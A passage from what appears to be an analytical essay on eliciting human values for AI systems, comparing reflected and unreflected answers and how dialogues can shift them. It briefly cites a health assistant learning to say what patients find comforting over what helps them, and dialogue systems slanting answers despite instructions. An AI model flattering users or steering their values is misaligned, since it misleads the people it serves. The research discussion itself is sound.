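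Everyone then completed a questionnaire about their own values. Compared with the readers, people who had talked with any of the three systems moved towards personal values, such as achievement, and away from social ones. The shift was small to moderate, at 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51). It had almost disappeared after the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

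This result matters a good deal for elicitation through dialogue, because a designer might use a thinking partner to help people reflect. A survey taken straight after the conversation would have recorded the temporary shift as the person's values. Questions about what is right tend to make people give more away, but these open conversations moved them towards self-interest, so reflection can evidently shift people either way, even when nobody intends to steer it.

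### Reflected or unreflected answers

The case for learning from reflected answers is strongest when a system will make important decisions for a long time. Quick ratings may favour whatever pleases people in the moment. Ghafouri and colleagues worry about a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting instead of what helps them. A patient who had time to think might well object to that, and her objection should count. Reflection can also correct identifiable mistakes.

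However, people live most of their lives without structured reflection, and their unreflected answers may better predict what they will accept. A system that overrides these answers with what people would say after a reflection exercise can become paternalistic, and it gives power to whoever designs the exercise. A company could include questions about generosity to get users to accept smaller shares, or have them reflect on what they deserve to get them to spend more.

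No format is neutral, because even when people answer without reflecting first, the designer's choice of default button or unit can move answers as much as an argument can. But a fixed question is easier to check than a dialogue, because a company can publish it and anyone can try another wording. A dialogue adapts to each person, so critics would have to examine thousands of conversations to find a slant, and Rahman's results suggest that a slant can appear even when the instructions forbid one.

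Waiting to see whether an answer lasts helps detect passing effects, such as the shift after the thinking partner. But it cannot separate reflection from persuasion, because Teng's participants kept their new ratings for two weeks. A better test is to have designers with opposing views each write a dialogue, then randomly assign each person to one of the dialogues. If people reach the same judgement after either dialogue, neither designer's slant can easily explain it.

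Suppose people like the woman in the example take 800 without reflection, 600 on average after one dialogue and 750 after the other. Both dialogues lowered the amount, which is some evidence that reflection on fairness makes such people take less, but there is no good evidence that the reflected answer is 600. A developer could honestly report a range of 600 to 750, along with the figure of 800 without reflection.

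When a person's answers give a range, a system can act if one option is acceptable throughout it. Otherwise it should ask her or leave the decision to her. Taking the midpoint would repeat the pooled model's mistake, especially where the ends of the range represent different principles. Someone torn between equal shares and shares proportional to investment may find a compromise harder to defend than either. Asking about every close decision, though, saves the user little work, and each question is another chance to influence her.

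Someone still has to decide which condition counts. More data can show how far answers move, how long the changes last and whether opposed dialogues lead to the same answer. But 800 and 600 are both sincere answers from the same person, and a developer can't determine by measurement which one a system should act on for her.

The user of a personal assistant could make that choice herself, for instance by telling the assistant to follow her considered view about gifts and her immediate wishes about lunch. A system that allocates kidneys affects people who never answered the questions, so a hospital or public body would have to choose openly how people are asked and give its reasons. It might ask people to judge behind a veil of ignorance, which led more participants in Weidinger's experiments to help the worst-off. Choosing the veil would partly determine the policy, so people who prefer another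 principle would have good reason to contest the procedure as well as the result.
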